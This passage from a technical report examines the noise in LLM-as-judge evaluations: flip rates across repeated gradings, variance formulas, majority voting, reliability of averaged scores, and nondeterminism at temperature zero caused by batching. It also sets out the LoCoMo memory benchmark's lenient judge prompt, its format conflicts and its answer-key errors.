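The experiment also changed the order of the answers at random between repeats. A judge that always chose the first answer would never change its verdict if the order were fixed, but here it would have a flip rate of about 50%. Some of the 13.6% may therefore be position bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 72% of the questions, which the study reports as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A, so the 72% could reflect a preference for the position, the answer or both.

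Yagubyan then calculated how often a smaller number of repeats would produce the same majority verdict as all 50. One repeat did so 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 repeats, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 repeats. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

More repeats would not settle disagreements between judges or prompts either. The two judges had different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

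The scores from 1 to 10 were noisy too, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 across repeats on the same answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gap between the two answers was 0.36 points. A tester would need more than 20 repeats of each answer to distinguish a gap that small from zero. It may be more sensible to accept that the two answers are about equally good.

Measuring agreement between judges from a single repeat can be misleading. In an older experiment, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024, *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*) had three judges choose the best of five responses 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1, but half of the 100 values were between 0.395 and 0.469, so the extremes were unusual.

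### Ten repeats on a company's chatbot

*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) studied a more typical business use, in which five models scored a company chatbot's answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model graded every answer ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

Completeness scores varied the most between repeats. A likely reason is that the judges had no reference showing what a complete answer should contain. Gemini 2.5 Flash was usually consistent, but at a temperature of 1 it gave a few answers an accuracy score of 0 in some runs and 1 in others. At a temperature of 0 its scores barely varied, while the Claude models became only slightly more consistent.

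In one case, a user asked for a diagram and the chatbot explained that it couldn't provide one. The Gemini judge gave this answer full marks for completeness because it explained the limitation, while a GPT-4 judge gave it 0.5 because it offered no alternative. Under the prompt's rules, an answer that says it cannot answer the question gets zero on every criterion. If that rule applied here, both judges broke it, and averaging more repeats would have made the score more precise but still wrong.

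### Benchmarks whose totals barely move

In larger tests, the noise in individual grades barely affects the total. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the Academy Awards that a film won. A program pairs each item in the candidate's list with the closest item in the reference, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair correct or incorrect. Missing or wrong items lower the question's score.

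The researchers graded the same answers from three models five times at a temperature of 0.7:

| Tested model | Lowest total | Highest total | Questions with the same score all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3465 | 0.3473 | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2794 | 0.2811 | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2526 | 0.2536 | 89.9% |

For Opus 4.6, the score changed at least once on about 1,240 questions, but the total moved by only 0.0008 because some scores went up while others went down, and a change often affected just one item in a list. The three totals moved by at most 0.0017. With 500 questions instead of 9,045, the same noise would move a total about four times as much, roughly 0.007.

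Changing the judge affected the total more than repeating the grading did. Qwen 3.5 27B gave the same Opus 4.6 answers a total of 0.362, compared with 0.346 from GPT-OSS-120B. That gap of 0.016 is 20 times the gap between the highest and lowest repeats.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a similar check on fewer answers. GPT-4o Mini graded 200 items ten times for each of four metrics. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

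The noise on individual items explains these widths. Repeated scores for the same item had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Dividing that by the square root of 200 gives 0.0035, and a 95% interval is about four times as wide, or 0.014. Scores from three different judges on the same items differed two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge.

### Where the error in an average comes from

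The studies with noisy verdicts and the benchmarks with steady totals are compatible. A simple formula shows why:

variance of the average = item / N + answer / (N × m) + judge / (N × m × k)

N is the number of questions, m is the number of answers the tested model writes to each question, and k is the number of times the judge grades each answer. The item variance measures how much the expected score differs between questions. The answer variance measures how much the expected score differs between answers to the same question, and the judge variance measures how much scores differ when the judge grades the same answer repeatedly.

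*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers in this way. Applying the same step again accounts for the variation between the judge's grades. The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger pool and that the noise in each answer and grade is independent.

Suppose the variances are 0.15 for items, 0.05 for answers and 0.02 for the judge. They sum to 0.22, the variance of right-or-wrong grades when accuracy is about 67%. A judge variance of 0.02 means two repeats disagree on 4% of answers. That rate is realistic, since Claude Opus 5.5 changed 2.7% of its verdicts when Han and colleagues repeated its grading without references.

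With 500 questions, one answer per question and one grade per answer, the variance of the average is 0.22 / 500 = 0.00044. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0210. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured accuracy of 67% could be about four points too high or too low.

The table shows the standard error for four designs. The first error column applies if the tester wants to know how the model would do on new questions of the same kind. The second treats the 500 questions as fixed, and the last treats both the questions and the answers as fixed.

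| Design | Grades needed | New questions | Fixed questions | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one grade | 500 | 0.0210 | 0.0118 | 0.0063 |
| Ten repeats | 5,000 | 0.0201 | 0.0102 | 0.0020 |
| Ten reruns, one grade each | 5,000 | 0.0177 | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |
| Twice the questions | 1,000 | 0.0148 | 0.0084 | 0.0045 |

Grading each answer ten times reduces the error for new questions by only 4%, because the judge's noise was a small part of that error. Having the tested model answer each question ten times, and grading each answer once, takes the same number of grades but reduces the error by 16%. This reduces the judge's noise just as much and also reduces the noise in the model's answers. Doubling the number of questions reduces the error by 29% and needs only a fifth as many grades.

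A tester who only wants to know whether a model improved on these particular questions can treat the question set as fixed, which removes the item variance from the formula. Reruns then reduce the error by more than two thirds, but the smaller error can't be used to judge how the model would do on other questions.

The ListQA and MÖVE checks correspond to the last column because they regraded the same answers to the same questions. Yagubyan looked at verdicts on individual questions, where N is 1 and random variation in the judge's grades doesn't average out. With a judge variance of 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.14 for a single grade and 0.0063 for the average of 500 grades.

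This also weakens a warning in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that a flip rate of 13.6% means 13.6 incorrect outcomes per 100 questions, enough to reverse rankings when models are up to 10 points apart. Some flips raise a model's total and others lower it, so they partly cancel. If each verdict counts as 0 or 1, the flip rates in the study imply a standard error of about 3 points on 100 questions. This noise could easily reverse a gap of 2 or 3 points but would rarely reverse one of 10.

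When two models answer the same questions, comparing their scores on each question removes the effect of the difficulty they share. If the models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.0297 to 0.0200 with the variances above. Ten repeats would reduce it to 0.0181, and ten reruns to 0.0122.

The largest source of noise varies between real tests. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers to each question from each model and graded each answer three times. The standard deviation between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings, so the variance was roughly 2.6 to 9.6 times as large. The paper therefore recommends collecting more answers instead of grading each one more times. Each grade was already the majority verdict of three judges, so a single judge would probably have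 been noisier.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that, apart from the choice of judge, differences between questions were the largest source of variation in individual scores on MT-Bench. These differences mattered much less on MindEval, where every test is a ten-turn therapy session scored on the same criteria. Answers also varied less on MindEval, presumably because random differences average out over ten turns.

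*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends having the tested model answer each question several times, but advises against changing its temperature to reduce the variance. A lower temperature can make the score steadier, but it also changes how the model answers, so the score may not reflect the answers users will get.

The formula leaves out the choice of judge. A lenient judge raises every score, and more questions, reruns or repeats do not change that. In *CyclicJudge*, differences in leniency between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in benchmark averages under the default design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance in ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and that another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items.

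### When a majority vote helps

For a verdict such as correct or incorrect, the usual way to combine repeats is a majority vote. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on some answer, and its repeats are independent. A vote among five repeats is right if at least three of them are, which happens 94% of the time:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

If the judge is wrong 60% of the time on another answer, the majority vote is wrong 68% of the time. For each answer, voting makes the judge's most frequent verdict more likely to be the final one.

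| Repeats | Right 80% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% |

A tester therefore can't predict from an overall accuracy of 80% how much voting will help. The judge might be right 80% of the time on every answer, or it might always be right on 80% of the answers and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting changes nothing.

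Qwen 3 in *Rating Roulette* was much closer to the latter. If it had had the same 79.4% chance of judging each summary correctly, a vote among three repeats would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. The vote actually reached 80.6%, so Qwen 3 must have tended to repeat most of its mistakes. More votes could not correct those repeated mistakes, but a clearer prompt or a better judge could correct some of them.

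Voting can also change a benchmark's total in a way that averaging doesn't. Suppose a judge accepts an answer in 40% of repeats. The average gives that answer 0.4, while the vote usually gives it 0. If many answers are like this, voting will produce a lower total than a typical single run. A tester should therefore not compare a model graded by majority vote with one graded once.

### How reliable an average score is

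For numerical scores, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of one score:

reliability of the average of k scores = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single score, such as the intraclass correlation between repeats. The formula follows because averaging k repeats divides the noise variance by k without changing the real differences between answers.

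del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, provide a real case. They asked models to plan a space mission that would mine asteroids, using a problem from an international competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each plan against criteria written by experts and gave one point for each criterion the plan met, up to 26. To test its consistency, the researchers had it score 20 plans by GPT-5 five times each. There was no reference answer.

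The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for one score and 0.937 for the average of five. The formula gives the same result:

5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.74 / 3.992 ≈ 0.937

This match isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the usual calculation of the second figure is algebraically equivalent to it. Both figures are also uncertain because there are only 20 plans. The 95% interval for a single score runs from 0.59 to 0.87.

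The gains shrink quickly as the number of repeats grows:

| Scores averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.748 | 0.856 | 0.899 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.983 |

Turning the formula round gives the number of repeats needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

To reach a reliability of 0.9, the judge of the mission plans would need four repeats, since three fall just short. GPT-4o-mini would need seven, because its scores in the Coin Flip study had an intraclass correlation of 0.575.

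del Campo and colleagues used a single score per plan in their main comparison because they had about 100 plans from each model. For comparing model averages, that was a sensible choice. Repeats would not have fixed the larger disagreement between judges. When four judges scored the same ten plans by GPT-5, their averages ranged from 10.75 to 19.75 out of 26.

### How many repeats are worth paying for

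Yagubyan recommends at least 10 repeats, and 50 for leaderboards and decisions about releasing a model. That many can make sense when a single close verdict matters. If the goal is an average score over a large test, the money is usually better spent elsewhere.

With the variances used above and a fixed set of questions, grading each answer twice is better than paying for more reruns only if writing an answer costs over five times as much as grading it. The threshold rises to 20 times if the tester can also add new questions for free. The ratio can be this high when the tested model is an agent that works for hours on each task and the judge reads only a short final answer.

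Some answers can't be replaced with new ones, such as a student's essay or yesterday's replies from a company's chatbot. If each grade has consequences for someone, the reliability of the individual score matters, and scoring each answer three to five times removes a good part of the noise.

A tester can estimate the judge variance by grading a sample of answers twice. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the two scores. If the verdicts count as 0 or 1 and 8 out of 200 change, the variance is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The tester can then use this value in the formula for the error to see whether more repeats would noticeably reduce it.

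Repeats also help more with some answers than with others. In the AILuminate data, the variance between repeats ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more of the repeats to answers whose scores vary more. Its method is designed to minimize the largest error on any single answer, which is a good goal if each score will be used separately.

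A simple method is to grade every answer three times and add more repeats only where the grades disagree. This saves money but misses many unstable answers. At a flip rate of 23.6%, the average for the less stable questions in the Coin Flip study, all three grades agree about 46% of the time.

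## Fixed seeds and temperature zero: a safety evaluation that changed its verdicts

A tester can try to remove a judge's noise, rather than average it out, by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed. Neither guarantees the same verdict every time, and some newer models no longer accept a temperature.

In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, an open-source tool for testing the safety of AI systems. Japan AISI (2026) describes it as a way to put the institute's guides on safety evaluation and red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave) into practice. Since October 2025, Japan AISI and several companies have been discussing how to improve it. The tool uses a judge model to mark items as pass or fail.

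Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev's code called the judge without setting a temperature or a seed. The provider applied its default temperature of 1.0, so borderline items could pass in one run and fail in the next. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, meaning that passes and fails were about equally common. This is roughly the highest disagreement possible with two verdicts.

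A few such items can decide an evaluation's result. Suppose a company will release a system only if it passes at least 90 of 100 items. The system clearly passes 86 and clearly fails 7, and the other 7 are coin tosses. It must pass at least 4 of those 7, which happens half the time. A report based on one run would not show this.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tamba made 690 calls to judges from two providers, with five combinations of settings, and the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still flipped. This happened even with the added setting top_k = 1, which limits the judge to the most likely next word. Since all seven items were borderline, a much smaller share would probably flip in an ordinary test.

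### What temperature and a seed control

Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a numerical score for every possible next word. The temperature, T, determines how these scores become probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(its score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all words

Suppose the next word is the verdict, and the only realistic options are "pass" with a score of 2.0 and "fail" with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "pass" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.6) = 7.39 / 12.34, or about 60%. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as widening the gap between the scores:

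| Temperature | Probability of "pass", gap of 0.4 | Probability of "pass", gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so software usually takes the word with the highest score. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used a tiny positive temperature instead.

At temperatures above zero, the model uses a random number to choose between the words. In the example with a 60% chance of "pass", it could draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "pass" if the number is below 0.6. If seed 1 produces 0.37, the verdict with that seed is always "pass". If seed 2 produces 0.82, the verdict is always "fail". Fixing the seed makes the verdict repeatable, but the item is still borderline. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so the seed should have no effect.

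A fixed seed also guarantees the same verdict only if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.55, which gives "pass" when the probability of "pass" is 60%. If the provider updates the model and that probability falls to 50%, the same seed gives "fail". The tester may not know about the update if the request uses a general model name, because the provider can switch that name to a new version. A dated name is safer because it refers to one version.

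Scale AI, which tests and builds AI systems, reported that results from the same evaluation changed by as much as 10% to 15% from one day to the next. It said one possible reason was that providers had changed their systems.

### How a verdict can change at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the judge's choice of word can change only if its scores for the possible words change. These scores do change slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them and the rounding depends on the order of addition.

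The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds along the way. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still affect the last ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

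A common explanation is that a chip's many processing cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication (the main operation in a language model) 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. The article instead traces the problem to the number of requests that a server handles together:

1. The server combines requests from many users into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
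2. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then add their partial results.
3. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.
4. The scores of the possible next words shift slightly. If the top two were nearly tied, a different word may now come first.
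5. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply may change too.

When a judge reasons before giving a verdict, a near-tie between two words early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument, and then to a different verdict on an answer that didn't seem borderline.

The server would give the same replies if every user sent the same requests again in the same batches, but a tester can't control what other users send. Private hardware alone doesn't solve this, because batch size also affects the arithmetic in standard software.

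Thinking Machines proposes routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software company's summary of that work, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with ordinary routines and the same output every time with the new ones. The new routines are slower, and in one example from a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

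Higher precision also helps, because smaller rounding errors change the outcome of fewer near-ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) presents a method that stores a model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all the calculations in 32 bits.

Outputs may also vary in models that send each word through only a few of their specialized parts, called experts. Scale AI explains that the other requests in the batch can affect which experts a word reaches.

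### How often verdicts change

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models compare the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. The server reported the same model version throughout. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts from real users, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least stable, with flip rates of 5% to 10%.

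Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed. On the comparisons where they did, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that verdicts changed on roughly one comparison in eight.

These flips had little effect on Gemini's overall results. Across all ten runs, the same models stayed in the top places, and none switched between beating the baseline model and losing to it. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed between about half of all pairs of runs.

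Ayyagari did not test whether batching caused the flips. All four judges ran on Google's cloud service, so differences between them could come from how that service runs each model as well as from the models themselves.

Yagubyan compared the same two judges at both temperatures. Setting the temperature to zero lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. One question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computing, but position bias could explain some of them if this test also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats.

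Flips at a temperature of zero may also be less of a fault than they seem. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that safety judges sometimes changed their preferred answer because their scores for the two options were nearly equal. Such a flip correctly indicates that the judge rated the answers about equally safe. The study still recommends repeating and averaging to show how uncertain the results are.

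A tester who averages several scores may not need a temperature of zero. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the known levels stayed at about 0.88. However, the responses came from three widely separated levels, which made them fairly easy to rank.

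### Three seeds on Thai bar-exam essays

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested repeated grading against a reference answer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Each LLM judge received a question from a mock Thai bar exam, the official grading rules, the reference answer and a candidate's essay, then scored the essay from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Three leading judges graded 15 essays at temperature zero with seeds 44, 45 and 46.

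| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha across seeds | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost exactly the same scores each time. GPT-5.4 Pro usually varied by less than half a point, but on one essay its standard deviation was 1.16, roughly what scores of 5, 5 and 7 would give.

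If the temperature really was zero, changing the seed should have had no effect. The three seeds are then three ordinary repeats, and the variation comes from something else, such as batching. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the temperature setting may instead have had no effect, as happens in Inspect when an OpenAI model is reasoning. With only 15 essays, the exact differences between the judges are uncertain.

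### Which judges still accept these settings

Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company removed the setting from version 1.0 of its Python library in August 2026, and a request that includes it can produce an error with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The November notes indicate that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it.

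For graders that use OpenAI's models, Microsoft's *Run a grader* lists optional fields for temperature, seed and reasoning effort, but some models may not use every setting.

OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to models from many companies, states that it ignores the temperature setting for Claude 4.7, so testers get no error message when they set one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report a temperature of zero for all 26 of their judges, but the setting probably had no effect on Claude 4.7 Opus, which they queried through OpenRouter.

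A tester can check whether a provider ignores the temperature setting by grading a few borderline answers 20 times at 0 and 20 times at 1. If the verdicts vary equally often at both settings, the provider may be ignoring it.

### Which seed does a paper mean?

Papers often report a "mean over three seeds", but there are at least four things a seed can control:

| Use of the seed | What differs between seeds | What the variation measures |
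|---|---|---|
| Training the tested model | Its starting weights or the order of its training examples | How much the result depends on one training run |
| Generating answers | The tested model's answers | How much the result depends on one set of answers |
| Drawing test items | The questions | How much the result depends on the chosen questions |
| Sampling the judge | The verdicts on the same answers | How much the judge's random choices affect the result |

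If the judge isn't completely stable, its noise adds to the variation in the first three cases too.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) deals with the second kind. It tested whether models consistently refuse harmful requests across different seeds and temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and complying 5.1% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 23.6% at 1.0. These temperatures applied to the tested model, so the result doesn't measure how stable the judge was.

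*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models imitate human users, uses seeds for two purposes. It selects up to 200 conversations from each dataset with one fixed seed, and separately repeats runs with different seeds to measure variation. The fixed seed lets other researchers select the same conversations, but they can't tell from it how the results would differ with other conversations.

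Suppose a paper reports that one model got 67% of 500 questions right and another got 69%, each as a mean over three seeds. With the variances from the previous section's example, the standard error of each mean would depend on what the seeds changed:

- 0.4 percentage points if only the judge's random choices changed
- 0.7 points if the tested model also wrote new answers
- 1.2 points if each seed also selected new questions

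A two-point lead is large compared with the first figure, but could easily be chance if the last one applies. Training the models again could add more variation, which none of these figures covers. So readers can't tell from "mean over three seeds" alone whether the second model is better. The paper needs to state what changed between seeds and what stayed the same.

### What to fix and what to record

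A tester should fix the judge's prompt and use a dated model version, and can also set the temperature and seed if the provider accepts them. The safest way to get exact repeatability is to run an open model on the tester's own hardware, keep the software and chips the same, and use routines whose results don't depend on batch size.

Exact repeatability may not last with a commercial provider. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one became unavailable during the study. Anthropic has since scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, another judge in the study, for retirement from its own service on November 30, 2026.

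Good records make it possible to check a result even after the judge has gone. They should include:

- the model version reported by the provider, the date and any service that passed on the request
- the settings in the request, and whether the provider applied them
- the tested model's answers and the judge's full replies
- what each seed controlled
- how often repeated verdicts disagreed

Tamba recommends reporting the last of these beside the scores. Ayyagari suggests at least five repeats and a confidence interval for the flip rate. A tester can also regrade the same small set of answers before each new evaluation. If many more verdicts change than usual, the provider may have changed the judge.

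Scale AI runs three wordings of the same judge prompt and combines the results, which reduced the variance by at least half. Averaging three independent results should reduce it by two thirds, so repeating one prompt three times might reduce random noise just as well. Using different wordings also makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Repeatable but arbitrary

In the earlier example, "pass" had a 60% chance at a temperature of 1. Fixing the seed would give the same verdict every time, but for about 40% of the possible seeds that verdict would be "fail". At a temperature of zero the verdict would always be "pass", and the result would not show that "fail" had a 40% chance at a temperature of 1. When a safety decision depends on the verdict, it may be better to grade each item several times at a higher temperature and have a person review the items whose verdicts differ.

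Sometimes the grading rules leave the verdict open. One of the Thai essays reached the right conclusions but did not name the section of the law that decided the case. The rules don't specify how many points to deduct for this omission. The three human examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Across all 15 essays, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the three models and 0.36 among the examiners.

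Claude would almost certainly give the essay 5.5 again, but that doesn't make 5.5 the correct mark. The Thai Bar Council would first have to decide how many marks to deduct for the omission.

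## LoCoMo: a memory benchmark scored by averaging ten runs

LoCoMo, a benchmark from 2024, tests how well AI systems remember long conversations. It has ten synthetic conversations, each between two people who talk about their lives over many sessions. They average about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A system processes a conversation and then answers questions about it. Each question has a short reference answer.

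*User as Code* (Li, 2026) follows one question from start to finish. In a session dated January 20, 2023, a man called Jon says he lost his job as a banker "yesterday", and the question asks when he lost it. To answer, a system must find the remark and combine it with the date of the session. Li's system answered "January 19, 2023", which the judge accepted. Another system, Mem0, answered that no information was available.

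Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, list the sizes of the four categories that most papers use:

| Category | What the question requires | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | One fact from one place | 841 |
| Temporal | Dates or the order of events | 321 |
| Multi-hop | Facts from several sessions | 282 |
| Open-domain | The conversation plus general knowledge | 96 |

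LoCoMo also has 446 adversarial questions, which the conversation doesn't answer. Most papers leave these out, so their scores cover 1,540 questions.

The benchmark is very popular. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 memory systems in *Harness the Memory* and found that LoCoMo and a similar benchmark, LongMemEval, made up 62% of the benchmark tests reported for them.

### The J score

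Many of these papers use a scoring method from *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the memory system of the same name. A judge compares each answer with the reference and labels it correct or wrong. The score, J, is the percentage labeled correct. The researchers, who work for the company that makes Mem0, did ten runs for each system and reported the mean and standard deviation.

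| System | Mean J | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 72.90 | 0.19 |
| Mem0 with graph memory | 68.44 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 66.88 | 0.15 |
| Zep | 65.99 | 0.16 |
| LangMem | 58.10 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's memory feature | 52.90 | 0.14 |
| A-Mem | 48.38 | 0.15 |

Giving the model the whole conversation, with no memory system, produced the best result. Zep, a rival company, cites this as a reason not to use LoCoMo to compare memory systems. Mem0 was faster, giving 95% of its answers within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when the model read the whole conversation.

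*Mem0* describes the judge as a separate, "more capable" model but doesn't name it. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) and Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo* both identify it as GPT-4o-mini. Penfield Labs builds memory software, and Hebb Mind is a competing project. If they are right, the judge was no more capable than the model that answered the questions, which was also GPT-4o-mini. Any self-preference would probably have raised every system's score, since the same model wrote all the answers.

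Chhikara and colleagues also don't say whether the systems answered the questions again in each run or the judge only regraded the same answers. Regrading is more likely, because they justify the ten runs by the judge's randomness and report no standard deviations for their word-overlap scores, which would have varied if the answers had changed.

The small spread supports the same conclusion. With the answer and judge variances used earlier (0.05 and 0.02), generating new answers in each run would give a standard deviation of about 0.67 points on 1,540 questions, and regrading the same answers would give about 0.36. The reported 0.15 is lower than both. However, the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so they may have generated new answers that hardly differed between runs.

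If the judge only regraded the same answers, a standard deviation of 0.15 implies that two runs disagreed on about 0.7% of them. Huang and colleagues found more disagreement. When they had GPT-4o-mini regrade 595 answers from LoCoMo and two other tests, 4.2% of the labels changed. Half of their sample had been labelled wrong, which may have made it harder to grade. Even at that rate of change, the total score would typically move by less than half a point.

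### A prompt that rewards staying on topic

The judge's prompt, which Chhikara and colleagues adapted from an earlier memory project, gives the example of a user who asks what they got on their last trip to Hawaii, with "A shell necklace" as the reference answer. The prompt tells the judge to be generous and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference.

Taken literally, this rule makes J a measure of relevance. "You bought a souvenir in Hawaii" touches on the same topic without telling the user what they bought, and "a wooden bracelet" touches on it but is false. The rule was probably meant to stop the judge from rejecting long answers that contain the right fact, but it doesn't require an answer to contain that fact.

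The rule for dates is stricter. The answer must refer to the same date or time period as the reference, in any format, so "May 7th" matches "7 May". The problem therefore affects temporal questions less, though "time period" is somewhat ambiguous. If the reference is "7 May 2023", a judge could reasonably accept or reject "spring 2023".

*Mem0* describes J as covering factual accuracy, relevance, completeness and contextual appropriateness. The prompt contains none of these terms and requires a single label, so readers can't tell from the score which of these qualities an answer lacked.

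*ERSkill* (August 2026) still uses a prompt that accepts answers on the same topic. Li also instructs the judge to be generous, but this version is safer because the judge must accept the same information in different words and reject factual errors.

### Replies that a program cannot read

The *Mem0* prompt also contains conflicting instructions about the reply's format. It requires a one-sentence explanation followed by CORRECT or WRONG, with a warning that including both words will break the evaluation script, and then requires only the label in JSON. A judge could write a sensible explanation that contains both words, and the script would be unable to read the reply.

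UK AISI's policy, described earlier, leaves unreadable verdicts out of the average. A program that instead counts those answers as wrong lowers the score. If 3% of the judge's replies are unreadable and two thirds of those would have been acceptances, J falls by 2 points, which is more than the 0.9-point difference between Mem0 and Zep.

Averaging ten runs would not fix this if the same answers cause the failure each time. The ranking could also change, because a system with long or oddly formatted answers may trigger more failures than the others.

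Such a score is hard to correct later if only the final labels were saved, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge limits on counting format failures afterward. *ERSkill* avoids some of the risk by asking the judge for only a 1 or a 0 in JSON, but then nobody can read the judge's reasons when a label looks wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

Penfield Labs checked the 1,540 reference answers against the conversations and found 99 errors that affect scores, or 6.4%. In one case, the reference identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB. The conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture captioned as a red sports car. The model name comes from the search terms used to find the picture, which no tested system sees. In another case, someone speaking on a Thursday mentions "last Saturday", and the reference gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

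Penfield Labs sells a competing kind of product and has an interest in discrediting the benchmark, but three experts who checked the grading for *LazyMem* (2026) found almost the same rate of wrong references. They found 19 in a set of 314 LoCoMo questions, or 6.1%.

The open-domain questions have a different weakness, because many of them ask for a guess. One asks what John's degree might be in, and the reference lists political science, public administration and public affairs. The memory system in *Mnemosyne* (2025) answered "Mechanical Engineering", and the judge marked it wrong. The developers argue that the conversation clearly supports their system's answer. They aren't neutral, but a question about what someone's degree might be can have several defensible answers, and a short reference can't cover them all.

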